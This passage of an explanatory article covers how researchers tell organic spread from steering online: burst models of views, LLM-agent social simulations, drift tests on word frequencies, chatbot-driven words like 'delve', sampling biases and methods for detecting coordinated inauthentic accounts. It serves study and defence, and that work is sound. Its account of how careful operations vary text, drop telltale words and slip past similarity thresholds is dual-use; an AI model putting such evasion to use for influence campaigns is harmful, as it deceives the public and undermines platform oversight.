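Totals vary widely around the average of ten. If the number of posts that each post triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, about 41% of outside posts trigger nothing. The standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the average. Two identical posts to the same crowd can therefore lead to very different numbers of posts, and the more successful one may have had no help.

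### The shape of a burst

Crane and Sornette tested the model on nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos got few views or had only random ups and downs. The other 500,000 or so had bursts, for which the model predicts three shapes, depending on what started the burst and how excitable the audience was:

| Origin of the burst | Branching ratio | Growth before the peak | Views t days after the peak | Views on day 10 compared with day 1 |
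|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock | Well below 1 | Very little | Proportional to 1/t^1.4 | 4% |
| Outside shock | Close to 1 | Very little | Proportional to 1/t^0.6 | 25% |
| Internal spread | Close to 1 | Substantial | Proportional to 1/t^0.2 | 63% |

Interest fades more slowly in an excitable audience because each viewer keeps bringing in others. Searches for "tsunami" jumped suddenly after the Indian Ocean disaster of December 2004 and then declined, while searches for "Harry Potter movie" built up before the film's release and fell almost symmetrically afterward.

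The three exponents are 1 + θ, 1 − θ and 1 − 2θ, where θ describes the spread of people's reaction times. A single value, θ = 0.4, fitted all three groups of videos. Part of this agreement came from how Crane and Sornette had sorted the videos. They used the share of views that fell on the busiest day, and a video with a small share must have had many views on other days. Growth before the peak was a better check. When they regrouped the videos by how fast interest faded, those with the slowest decline had grown much more before the peak, as the model predicts.

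The category of "outside" causes is too broad to identify steering. YouTube may have featured the video, a newspaper may have written about it, or someone may have paid for advertising or spam. All of these enter the equation through V(t), as would an operator with 200 accounts. An operator who added posts gradually could also imitate the slow build-up of word of mouth. The shape of a burst is therefore evidence of how the audience responded, but it provides little evidence of whether anyone intended the burst. *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences* adds that external and internal causes are "intimately entangled" most of the time.

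Tim Graham and three colleagues tried to recover the outside input itself. In a conference abstract reproduced in *Panel: Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour in Social Media* (Bruns, 2021), they describe applying a related model to 16.5 million tweets that linked to ten sources of hyperpartisan or fake news, to infer when hidden managers had scheduled promotion. They reported finding new networks of inauthentic accounts. The results were preliminary, and a burst of outside input could also be news, so the inference needs support from evidence about the accounts.

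### A small push on an excitable crowd

If an operator adds ten posts to a crowd with a branching ratio of 0.9, the total will be 100 posts on average. The operator wrote only a tenth of them, but without the operator there would have been none. In a calmer crowd, with a ratio of 0.5, the same ten posts would have led to a total of just 20. An operator who was aiming for the 100-post surge did steer the outcome, but most of the posts came from people reacting to one another. It would therefore be misleading either to call the surge 10% steered or to give the operator sole credit for its size.

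The operator's contribution also depends on what else is prompting people to post. If a rise in electricity prices has already prompted 100 outside posts, the same crowd will turn them into about 1,000, and the operator's ten will raise the total to about 1,100. The operator's effort and aim are the same as before, but the surge would have happened without the operator's posts.

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes an experiment that comes close to this situation. Researchers inverted the displayed popularity of songs in an online music market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared popular and vice versa. They changed only these numbers, and participants did all the downloading. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

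Influence can also work without adding any posts. An operator might make a message more provocative, or a platform might show each post to more people, and either would raise the branching ratio. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.92 takes the average total per outside post from 10 to 12.5, a 25% increase. An analyst who searched for suspicious accounts would find none. If someone raised the ratio to spread the topic, and not just to keep people reading, this would be diffuse optimization pressure.

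### A social network of simulated users

People often blame ranking systems for features of social media such as echo chambers and the prominence of extreme voices. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested whether these would appear on a minimal platform with 500 simulated users. Each user was a copy of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, with a persona drawn from a survey of American voters. Over 10,000 steps, they posted about news, reposted one another and chose whom to follow.

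Three familiar problems appeared:

- **Partisan separation.** About 92% of the links between users stayed within one political camp.
- **Concentrated attention.** A tenth of the users had 75–80% of the followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts.
- **An advantage for partisans.** More partisan users got slightly more followers and reposts, although the correlations were only about 0.1.

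Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. However, half of each user's timeline in the basic version of their simulation consisted of widely reposted posts from strangers, which amounts to a simple engagement ranking. A version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order provides better evidence. In that version, the most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203, and the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51 (0 means everyone has equally many, and values near 1 mean one user has almost all of them). Partisan separation did not fall, and the advantage for partisan users grew. In this simulation, ranking caused much of the concentration of followers but was not needed for the other two problems.

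They tried five other changes, all more extreme than a real platform would be likely to adopt. Favouring less-reposted posts reduced concentration somewhat. Showing users more posts from the opposing side had little effect, because users kept engaging with their own side. Promoting posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning cut the share of links within one camp to about 87% and weakened the advantage for partisans, but made attention more concentrated. Hiding follower and repost counts, or hiding users' biographies, barely changed the structure of the network.

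The separation may have come largely from the personas, which could include statements that the user loved one party's politicians and hated the other's. In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) reran the simulation with the feed that favours the opposing side and removed these statements from the agents' instructions. When they also removed the statements of party identity, links between the parties increased significantly, even though the agents kept their liberal or conservative views. With the full personas there had been almost no such links, whereas on the real Twitter, 20–33% of partisan following crossed party lines. Separation is hardly emergent if agents avoid the other party because they were told that they hate it.

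Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, point out that language models have been trained on the scientific literature on social networks, so they may be reproducing known findings when they appear to generate a pattern afresh. A simulation, like any invisible-hand story, may also miss the real cause. Larooij and Törnberg note that Schelling's model made segregation seem to emerge naturally while leaving out structural racism and redlining, the practice of denying loans to particular neighbourhoods. Such a story can draw attention away from deliberate policy.

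Comparisons of simulated users with real people give mixed results. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tried to imitate English- and German-language users of X, and argue that researchers should test a simulation's realism in the same setting where they fitted its parts. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, added news posts to simulated users' feeds and compared the results with those of a field experiment on YouTube. For each percentage point that news gained in the feed, its share of engagement rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points in the simulation, and its share of viewing rose by about 1.4 points on YouTube.

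The match is close, but it concerns how individuals respond to a feed. The simulated feeds did not change in response to what users did, so the comparison doesn't test whether such users would together produce realistic patterns. Li and colleagues also found that moving news to the top of the feed had by far the largest effect. They advise caution about its size because their agents read the whole feed as one long text, and language models are known to favour certain positions in such texts.

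Bluesky, a social network similar to X, offers some evidence from real users because its default feed shows the newest posts first. Failla, Mesina and Rossetti (2026), in *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky*, analysed 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes from 2023, and found that in 74.5% of them, the post had reached the user through an account they already followed. Even so, *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) reports that the network developed tight clusters and a few highly connected accounts, much like established platforms. Users may have brought some of that structure with them, since many joined in waves from other platforms and could have rebuilt the audiences they had there.

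## Selection, drift and what the observer gets to see

In all of these crowds, factors such as a song's quality, its place in a list, or users' existing opinions favoured some posts or songs over others. But a word or hashtag can also spread by luck, when nothing favours it. Evolutionary biologists have tools for checking whether this has happened, because a gene can become common by luck too.

### Random copying as a null model

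Suppose a community writes the same number of posts, N, every day, each with one hashtag. The author of each new post picks one of yesterday's posts at random and copies its hashtag, or occasionally invents a new one. Models like this are called *neutral* because, as *Memory-cognizant generalization to Simon's random-copying neutral model* (2021) explains, they assume no variant has an intrinsic advantage.

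*Drift* is change in a variant's frequency caused by random copying alone. *Directional selection* is a consistent bias in what people copy or keep, whatever its source. Under drift alone, a hashtag with share x of today's posts has an expected share of x tomorrow, with a standard deviation of √(x(1 − x)/N), where N is the number of daily posts. A hashtag in half of 100 daily posts will typically move by 5 percentage points in a day and 24 points in 25 days. With 10,000 daily posts, it will typically move by 2.5 points in 25 days. Drift therefore matters most in small communities and for things that people rarely mention.

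Random copying also keeps changing which items are most popular. *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models* (2011) examines a simple formula, y√μ, for how many entries change at each update in a chart of the y most popular items, where μ is the share of choices that are new inventions. If 1% of posts introduce a new hashtag, a top 40 should gain about 40 × 0.1 = 4 new entries per update, even though nobody is promoting or suppressing anything. The formula is only approximate in the model described above, and it fails in a similar model called the Moran model.

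Other versions of the null model add limited attention or memory. In *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (2013), competition for space on users' screens is enough to make a few memes extremely popular while others get no attention. Memory affects how much drift to expect. If people copy from everything ever posted, each meme's share of posts stabilizes as posts accumulate, but if they copy only recent posts, the shares keep drifting. An analyst who picks the wrong version may mistake ordinary drift for a bias.

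### The frequency increment test

Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, devised a test that does not require knowing N. It starts with a variant's share at three or more times. For each interval, one calculates a rescaled increment:

Y_i = (v_i − v_{i−1}) / √(2 v_{i−1} (1 − v_{i−1}) (t_i − t_{i−1}))

Here v_i is the share at time t_i. Under drift, a rise is as likely as an equally large fall, at least while the share is well away from 0 and 1, so the increments centre on zero. Their typical size varies, because shares near 50% move more than shares near the extremes and longer intervals allow more movement. Dividing by the square root removes both differences. The rescaled increments should then all follow the same bell-shaped distribution, with mean zero and, in the copying model above, variance 1/(2N).

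The remaining question is whether a few numbers with an unknown variance have an average of zero, and statisticians answer it with the t-test:

t = Ȳ / (S/√L)

Ȳ is the average of the increments, S is their standard deviation, and L is how many there are. If drift is the only influence, t follows Student's t-distribution with L − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose the share of posts on some topic that use a certain slogan is 0.10, 0.14, 0.17, 0.22 and 0.26 in five successive weeks:

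| Interval | Change | Divisor | Rescaled increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.424 | 0.094 |
| 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.491 | 0.061 |
| 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.531 | 0.094 |
| 0.22 to 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.586 | 0.068 |

The average is 0.0795 and the standard deviation is 0.0173, so t = 0.0795/(0.0173/√4), or about 9.2. With 3 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.003, so we can reject drift.

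Now suppose the share had gone 0.10, 0.18, 0.14, 0.25, 0.26. The start and end are the same as before, but t is only about 1.3 and the p-value about 0.30. The test detects a steady rise, however large or small, so it is better at detecting an operator who pushes a slogan evenly than one who posts in bursts.

The test can also miss strong biases. Feder and colleagues found that its power falls when selection is very weak, because noise hides the trend, and when it is very strong, because the variant takes over within the first few measurements and later ones add no information. When they applied the test to viruses that had evolved at rising temperatures, only one mutation gave a significant result, although most were probably beneficial. The samples contained at most ten viruses each. Since online bursts often last hours or days, daily counts may contain too few useful points.

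### Thirty-six English verbs

Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, used the test to ask whether chance alone could explain changes in English. An earlier version, Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), *Evolutionary forces in language change*, describes the data. For 36 verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", the team counted about 704,000 uses in American texts from 1810 to 2009.

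The test rejected drift for six verbs at p < 0.05. In four of them ("dove", "woke", "lit" and "snuck"), the irregular form was becoming more common, contrary to the usual expectation that verbs become regular. Even if all 36 verbs had only drifted, the test would have rejected drift for about 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 of them, so roughly 30% of the six may be false alarms. The same test on 10,000 drifting hashtags would produce about 500 false alarms.

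The team also studied how "do" entered sentences such as "You did not ask", which replaced "You asked not". They could reject drift for negative statements (p = 0.01) and negative commands (p = 0.02), but not for questions, where "do" first became common. They suggest that "do" spread in questions by chance and that speakers then favoured it elsewhere, perhaps for consistency. An online slogan could also spread by chance at first and later because people favour it. But failing to reject drift in questions does not show that chance caused the change, and the team had only 513 negative questions.

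Researchers have to group 200 years of texts by date before they can calculate shares. Ahern and colleagues show that, after grouping, a share that only drifts can follow the smooth S-shaped curve that linguists have often taken as a sign of selection. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the verb analysis with 13 ways of grouping the dates. The broad finding held, since between three and seven verbs passed the threshold in most groupings, but which verbs passed depended on the grouping. "Sneak" passed with almost every grouping that put similar numbers of uses in each period, but with none that used periods of equal length. Only four verbs passed under most groupings, and none passed under all of them.

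Karjus and colleagues also simulated series with a known amount of selection. With no selection, the test gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as it should, but grouping the data into periods raised the rate, presumably because it smoothed out the noise. With very strong selection, using only ten periods made the test miss more than 90% of cases. The test also fails when a form gains favour and then loses it, since the rise and the fall cancel out.

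The verb "burn" shows how grouping data into long periods can hide a change. The original analysis found that drift alone could explain the shift from "burnt" to "burned", but its first period was so long that "burned" already made up 86% of uses in it. With ten-year periods, the share of "burned" rises from 36% to 62% to 82% in the first three decades, which looks much more like strong selection. Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) later applied a newer method, which they found more reliable, in *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change*. The preprint gives a p-value of 0.004 for "burn".

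Someone studying a hashtag has the same freedom to count by the minute, hour or day. A result that appears under only one of these choices is weak evidence, and an analyst should report the results from the others too.

### A bias can come from anywhere

Rejecting drift establishes that copying was biased but not who or what biased it. In the simulations by Karjus and colleagues, a new use adopts the favoured variant with probability

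q = x(1 + s) / (x(1 + s) + 1 − x)

where x is the variant's current share and s is the strength of selection. Suppose a slogan has 20% of posts and s = 0.1. Its expected share in the next round is then 21.6%. The reason may be that users like the slogan 10% more than its rivals, that the platform's ranking system shows it 10% more often, or that an operator's accounts make each existing use 10% more visible. All three predict the same series of shares, so their likelihood ratio is 1, and a longer series or a smaller p-value will not help.

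An operator whose own posts make up a constant 1% of all posts would leave a different pattern. A slogan that starts at a 1% share would gain about 1 percentage point in the first round. A 10% preference among users would add only about 0.1 points, because there are few uses to copy. Rapid growth from almost nothing therefore suggests a source outside the copying process. That source may just as well be a news event, as it was for sudden bursts of video views.

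The test also misses an operator who wants to keep things as they are. If an operator holds a slogan at 60% by pushing back whenever it moves, the increments average zero and the result looks like drift. Unusually small movements would be a clue, but the t-test can't detect that they are unusual because it treats the size of random movements as unknown.

Historians of language sometimes know from other records that an official body or a grammar book promoted a form. Karjus and colleagues leave open whether the data alone could distinguish top-down planning from grassroots change. For online campaigns, too, identifying who caused a bias requires other evidence, such as account records.

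### Why scientists started to "delve"

The spread of "delve" in scientific abstracts is a difficult case for anyone who infers steering from a strong bias. Chatbots, which companies deliberately optimise, caused much of the rise, but there is no sign that anyone wanted scientists to use the word.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, studied 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They calculated the share of abstracts that contained each of 26,657 words in each year. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to estimate what each word's share would have been in 2024 without chatbots. They left 2023 out of the trend because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, might already have affected that year's abstracts.

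"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. Single words had reached large ratios before, such as "zika" at 40 in 2017, but the number and kind of words were more unusual. Kobak and colleagues counted 454 words with excess use in 2024, compared with at most 190 in any year of the Covid pandemic. Almost all the pandemic words were about content, such as "respiratory", whereas 379 of the 2024 words were matters of style.

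These words also give a minimum for the share of abstracts that a language model had processed. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, so if models caused the excess, they had processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. To get a higher minimum, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from a list. A list of ten common words gave 13.4% and a separate list of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, so they put the minimum at 13.5%.

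The true figure was probably much higher. Some abstracts would have contained these words anyway, and *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) corrects for this. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts in its collection of open-access papers contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. The extra 17 points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so models had processed at least 17/67, or 25%, of them. Combining many such words, the paper estimates that models had helped with 31% of abstracts in 2024, and with some part of 89% of full papers by December 2025.

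Both calculations assume that the old trends would have continued. Authors may also have picked up these words from reading chatbots' prose, and word counts cannot distinguish that from direct use of a chatbot. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower.

The frequency increment test can miss a shift of this kind. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives the share of abstracts containing "enhance" in journals from the publisher MDPI as 3.1%, 3.2%, 4.9%, 8.9% and 11.6% for 2021 to 2025. The share barely moved at first and then rose unevenly, so the test does not reject drift at the usual threshold (t = 2.6, p = 0.08). But for drift to typically produce a jump like the one from 4.9% to 8.9%, N would have to be about 30, and there were more than 200,000 abstracts a year.

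Chatbots are a convincing explanation because several kinds of evidence besides the timing support it. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) listed 50 words whose use had jumped without an obvious reason, then had ChatGPT rewrite about 10,000 abstracts from 2020, working from summaries. ChatGPT overused 21 of the 50 words. It did not overuse "mash", although use of that word had risen tenfold.

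The words also began to appear together. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that the correlation between "underscore" and "delve" across papers rose from 0.018 in 2022 to 0.311 in 2024, as we would expect if one source was adding both words to the same papers. A shared tool can make people write alike without any contact among them, but an observer who had never heard of chatbots might have mistaken the pattern for a campaign by thousands of authors.

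Chatbots seem to overuse these words partly because companies train models on the judgements of people who compare pairs of answers. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, one with this kind of training and one without. The trained version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, and the other used it less than once. They then showed people pairs of abstracts with similar content, one containing many more of the words that the trained version favoured. People chose that abstract in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

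This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The two versions of Llama differed in other ways too, and the abstracts may have differed in style beyond these words. Juzek and Ward also removed abstracts containing "delve" and other notorious examples, because readers had become wary of them. A similar experiment in their 2024 study, which included "delve", was inconclusive.

A 52.4% preference is so weak that detecting it reliably in one rater would take thousands of choices. Many such judgements could still have changed the vocabulary of a model that millions of people use. This resembles diffuse optimization pressure, except that nobody intended the result. The companies wanted answers that people would prefer, the raters were choosing the better text, and researchers wanted help with their papers. Juzek and Ward call the overuse an "accidental byproduct". If raters had disliked "delve",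 the same training would have made it rarer.

Later events fit this account. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that the best-known chatbot words began to decline in April 2024 in abstracts on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers. Researchers had drawn attention to these words shortly before. In the MDPI journals, "delve" fell from 0.3% of abstracts in 2024 to 0.1% in 2025, while "enhance" kept rising. Authors probably kept using chatbots but removed the words that would give them away. Operators can do the same once they know which signs investigators look for.

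### Studying only what went viral

The tests so far assume that the analyst sees a fair selection of cases, but investigators usually start from something that has already spread. This can create an *observation selection effect*, a distortion caused by only some cases reaching the observer. Feder and colleagues mention the problem in genetics, where analysing only the variants that became common biases the results.

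Suppose that 1,000 slogans each have a 10% share in their own community, and that people copy at random. About 200 of the slogans will reach 50%, and the other 800 will disappear without reaching it. This is because drift does not change the average share, and 200 slogans at 50% and 800 at zero still average 10%. An analyst who studies only the 200 successes will find that every one of them grew fivefold. The t-test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to all 1,000 slogans, so the analyst can't assume that it holds among the successes.

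Kobak and colleagues largely avoided this problem by examining every reasonably common word rather than starting from "delve". They applied the same calculation to earlier years as well as 2024. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point, which showed how unusual the later changes were.

Studying only successes can also make unrelated things look connected. Suppose that bots boost 10% of 10,000 posts and that 10% of posts are outrageous, with no connection between the two. A post that is boosted, outrageous or both has a 20% chance of going viral, and any other post has a 1% chance:

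| Type of post | All posts | Viral posts |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted and outrageous | 100 | 20 |
| Boosted only | 900 | 180 |
| Outrageous only | 900 | 180 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 81 |

In this example, bots boosted 10% of the outrageous posts and 10% of the rest. Among viral posts, they boosted 20 of the 200 outrageous ones (10%) but 180 of the other 261 (69%). The percentages differ because a viral post that isn't outrageous probably had some other help, and here the only other help is from bots. An analyst who looked only at viral posts might wrongly conclude that operators avoid outrageous material.

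The false connection can also go in the opposite direction. If a post has a 20% chance of going viral when it is both boosted and outrageous, and a 1% chance otherwise, bots will have boosted 69% of the viral outrageous posts and 10% of the other viral posts. The analyst might then conclude that operators prefer outrage. Avoiding both mistakes requires including posts that failed to spread, which are harder to find because few people saw them.

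### Learning only from the operations that platforms caught

Most of what researchers know about information operations comes from accounts that platforms have removed and labelled. Suppose 100 operations are active. Sixty are careless and post identical text from many accounts, while 40 are careful and vary the text. If a platform catches half of the careless operations and 5% of the careful ones, it will label 30 careless operations and 2 careful ones. Careless operations then make up 94% of the labelled cases but 60% of all cases.

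A detector that recognises 95% of careless operations and 10% of careful ones would find about 90% of the labelled operations. It would find fewer than half of the 68 that the platform had missed, which are the ones a new detector would be most useful for finding. A high benchmark score on labelled operations may therefore be weak evidence of how many unknown ones a method can find.

Labels can also make an argument circular. If a platform removes accounts because they post at the same time, researchers will find that removed accounts tend to post at the same time, whether or not operators generally work that way. Any genuine users the platform removed by mistake will strengthen the pattern.

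The search for replacement accounts has a related weakness. Merhi and colleagues found very few for Russia's Internet Research Agency, but they looked only among accounts that Twitter had also removed. They would have missed any replacement that Twitter never caught, so the low count may mean that the agency had become better at hiding.

The same caution applies to the reach of influence operations. Many of the operations that platforms catch have tiny audiences, but removing an operation early also stops its audience from growing. Operations with large audiences may attract more investigators, which would bias the sample toward them. Without knowing how detection depends on reach, we can't tell whether labelled operations have larger or smaller audiences than is typical.

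Wildlife biologists estimate how many animals they have missed by trapping twice and counting those caught both times. Investigators could try something similar with two separate teams. In the example above, each team would catch 32 operations on average, and about 15 of these would be caught by both teams. If the teams' catches were independent, the estimated total would be about 32 × 32/15 = 68 operations. The true total is 100. The estimate is too low because both teams easily find the careless operations and miss most of the careful ones.

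## Coordination: when acting alike is more than coincidence

Investigators often spot an operation because several accounts behave more alike than strangers would. But fans, activists and readers of the same newspaper also behave alike, so it is hard to know how much similarity to expect from accounts that aren't coordinating.

### Coordinated, inauthentic or automated

*Coordination* means that accounts act together by arrangement, beyond what shared interests, shared news and chance explain. *Inauthenticity* is deception about who is behind an account. *Automation* means using software to post or react without a person performing each act.

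Coordination, inauthenticity and automation can each occur without the other two. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 122 papers, gives the example of small investors who organised on Reddit in January 2021 against hedge funds betting on a fall in GameStop's share price. They coordinated without needing fake identities or bots. A restaurant owner who writes a glowing review under an invented name is inauthentic, but works alone and without automation. An openly labelled account that posts earthquake readings straight from a sensor is only automated.

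Many operations combine these. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a commercial operation in Israel that combined all three, using an AI model to write and post comments automatically from fake accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also removed a Russian network that promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 election. That network repeatedly boosted genuine news articles that suited its aims, and nothing in those articles could have revealed the network.

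### From a Facebook rule to a research field

The phrase "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" comes from a company rule. On July 31, 2018, Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts for breaking its "ban on coordinated inauthentic behavior" (Gleicher, 2018, *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook*). A few months later, it defined the term as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing.

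Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, explained that Facebook's rule against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" concerns behaviour and not content because most of what manipulation campaigns share isn't provably false, and would be acceptable political speech if it came from a genuine audience. By then Facebook used the term only for campaigns in which fake accounts were central, and had a separate category for spam and other tricks for making money.

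The wording kept changing. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) added a purpose, "to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal". Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, drops that purpose but requires particularly sophisticated deception that centres on false identities and involves operators who try to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also banned networks that misled people about how popular something was, but the current list doesn't mention popularity.

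Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, conclude that Meta's narrowing definition of such behaviour lets activity stay on the platform that the company would once have removed. The definition has also widened in at least one respect, since a network with no interest in public debate could now qualify. Meta's totals since it began reporting, such as 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China, combine removals under several definitions, so counts of operations over time need careful interpretation.

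Two cases show how much depends on the wording of this policy. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not intend to attend. Facebook's head of security said that the company would not have acted against them under the policy, because they had not used fake accounts or tried to mislead Facebook's users. WIRED's *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* describes another case from that year, in which Facebook and Twitter removed accounts after *The Washington Post* revealed that their comments were part of an effort led by Turning Point Action, a conservative group. Readers would have taken these comments for the spontaneous opinions of separate people.

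In 2021 Facebook added a rule against "coordinated social harm" that did not require deception. It immediately used the rule to shut down much of a German network promoting the Querdenken conspiracy theory, according to Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021). Platforms also judge the same campaign differently. Google and Twitter classed Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign against Hong Kong's democracy movement, as an influence or information operation. Reddit found the campaign's posts one-sided and low-quality but did not think they broke the rules.

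The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), argues that coordination and authenticity are matters of degree, and that drawing the line involves value judgements. In *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025) prefer the term “coordinated social media manipulation”, which they define as the orchestrated activity of multiple accounts to make content more visible and deceive audiences. Hurcombe (2025), as summarised in the research notes *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, makes a more political objection, arguing that Meta's use of “coordinated inauthentic behavior” draws attention away from the platform's own design and from verified hyperpartisan accounts.

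Researchers adopted the term but could not use the company's methods, because a platform can look at logins and devices while outsiders mostly see public actions. Mannocci and colleagues found that most studies borrow Facebook's 2018 definition, which is about deception. Those that write their own mostly describe what their software measures, such as "exceptional similarity" or a "surprising lack of independence". Researchers may therefore accuse accounts of deception when they have only measured that the accounts acted alike. In *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour*, Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026) stress that such false positives can silence activists.

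Mannocci and colleagues propose a broader definition of coordination that treats authenticity, harm and degree of organisation as separate dimensions. It includes viral trends that people join by imitating one another, as "non-orchestrated" coordination. A detector that flags such a trend is correct under this definition, but it hasn't found accounts that arranged to act together.

### From shared links to clusters

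Most detection methods follow the same four steps:

1. **Collect co-actions.** A *co-action* is two accounts acting on the same item, for example by sharing one link, using one hashtag or reposting one post. Some methods count only co-actions that are close in time.
2. **Measure how similar each pair of accounts is.** The method lists how often each account used each item, gives rare items more weight, and compares the lists.
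3. **Build a network.** Each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts if they are similar enough.
4. **Look for clusters.** Software searches the network for groups with unusually many or unusually strong lines among their members.

The weighting in step 2 makes a large difference. A common formula gives an item the weight ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a hashtag that 500 of them used has a weight of 1.1, and a link that only 10 of them shared has a weight of 4.6. Multiplying these weights by the number of uses gives each account a list of numbers x, and the similarity of accounts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

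s = Σ x_a x_b / (√Σ x_a² × √Σ x_b²)

The sums run over all items. The result is 0 if the accounts have no items in common and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions. Suppose two accounts each use the popular hashtag four times and each post a different rare link once. Their similarity is 0.94 without weights and 0.48 with them, because the hashtag, which half of all accounts used, now counts for much less. If they had posted the same rare link, their similarity would be 1 with or without weights.

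Researchers have no agreed thresholds for what counts as "similar enough" in step 3 or for how close in time two actions must be, so each analyst has to choose them. Step 4 has a more serious problem, because clustering software divides any network into groups, even a random one, and a popular score for how well a network divides can be high for random networks too.

Large numbers of accounts make coincidences inevitable. Ten thousand accounts form almost 50 million pairs. If every account acted independently, about 500,000 of those pairs would still have a p-value below 0.01.

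### Ordinary accounts as a yardstick

One remedy is to run the same analysis on ordinary accounts. This changed the answer to whether governments help with one another's information operations. Wang and colleagues had earlier reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states, because accounts from one state's operations replied to, reposted or mentioned accounts from another's.

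*Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 Twitter campaigns and a control group of accounts that discussed the same topics during the same period. It looked at reposts and replies between accounts from different states, and at five kinds of similarity, such as sharing the same links or reposting the same account within ten seconds.

For reposts and replies, they gave each account a suspiciousness score:

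score = (S / all of the account's reposts) × (S / all original posts from the other state's accounts)

Here S is the number of times the account reposted the other state's accounts, and replies are counted the same way. If an account makes 20 reposts and 10 of them are from a campaign that wrote only 100 posts, its score is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If an account makes 1,000 reposts and 10 of them are from a campaign that wrote 10,000 posts, its score is 0.00001. Both accounts reposted the other state's campaign ten times, but the busier account could easily have done so by chance.

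Pantè and colleagues then checked whether scores and similarities tended to be higher for the operations than for the control accounts. Only nine of their 197 comparisons pointed toward cooperation, and the lowest p-value among those nine was 0.39. The link between the operations of Qatar and those of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had looked strong in the overall totals, but its p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies.

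Wang and colleagues' evidence for cooperation therefore disappears once we account for how ordinary users behave in the same conversations. The states may still have cooperated, since two governments that agreed to cover different topics would leave few co-actions. Pantè and colleagues also warn that choosing control accounts by hashtag can capture broader or narrower conversations than the operation's own.

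### Shuffling who shared what

Another approach is to build the comparison by shuffling the suspicious data itself, as in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026). The data can be laid out as a table with one row for each time an account used a hashtag, with accounts in one column and hashtags in the other. Shuffling only the hashtag column leaves every account as active and every hashtag as popular as before, but makes it random who used which hashtag.

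The p-value for two accounts is the probability that they would be at least as similar as they really are if their hashtags were random in this way. Full shuffling would take too much computation, so Silva and colleagues approximate it with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels. They do the same for links and reposts.

If accounts chose hashtags at random, the typical similarity of two equally active accounts would rise from about 0.2 when each had used 10 hashtags to more than 0.9 when each had used 500. In data about a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, meaning that two accounts that busy would usually be even more similar by chance. Any method that flags all pairs above a fixed similarity will therefore mostly flag very active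 people.

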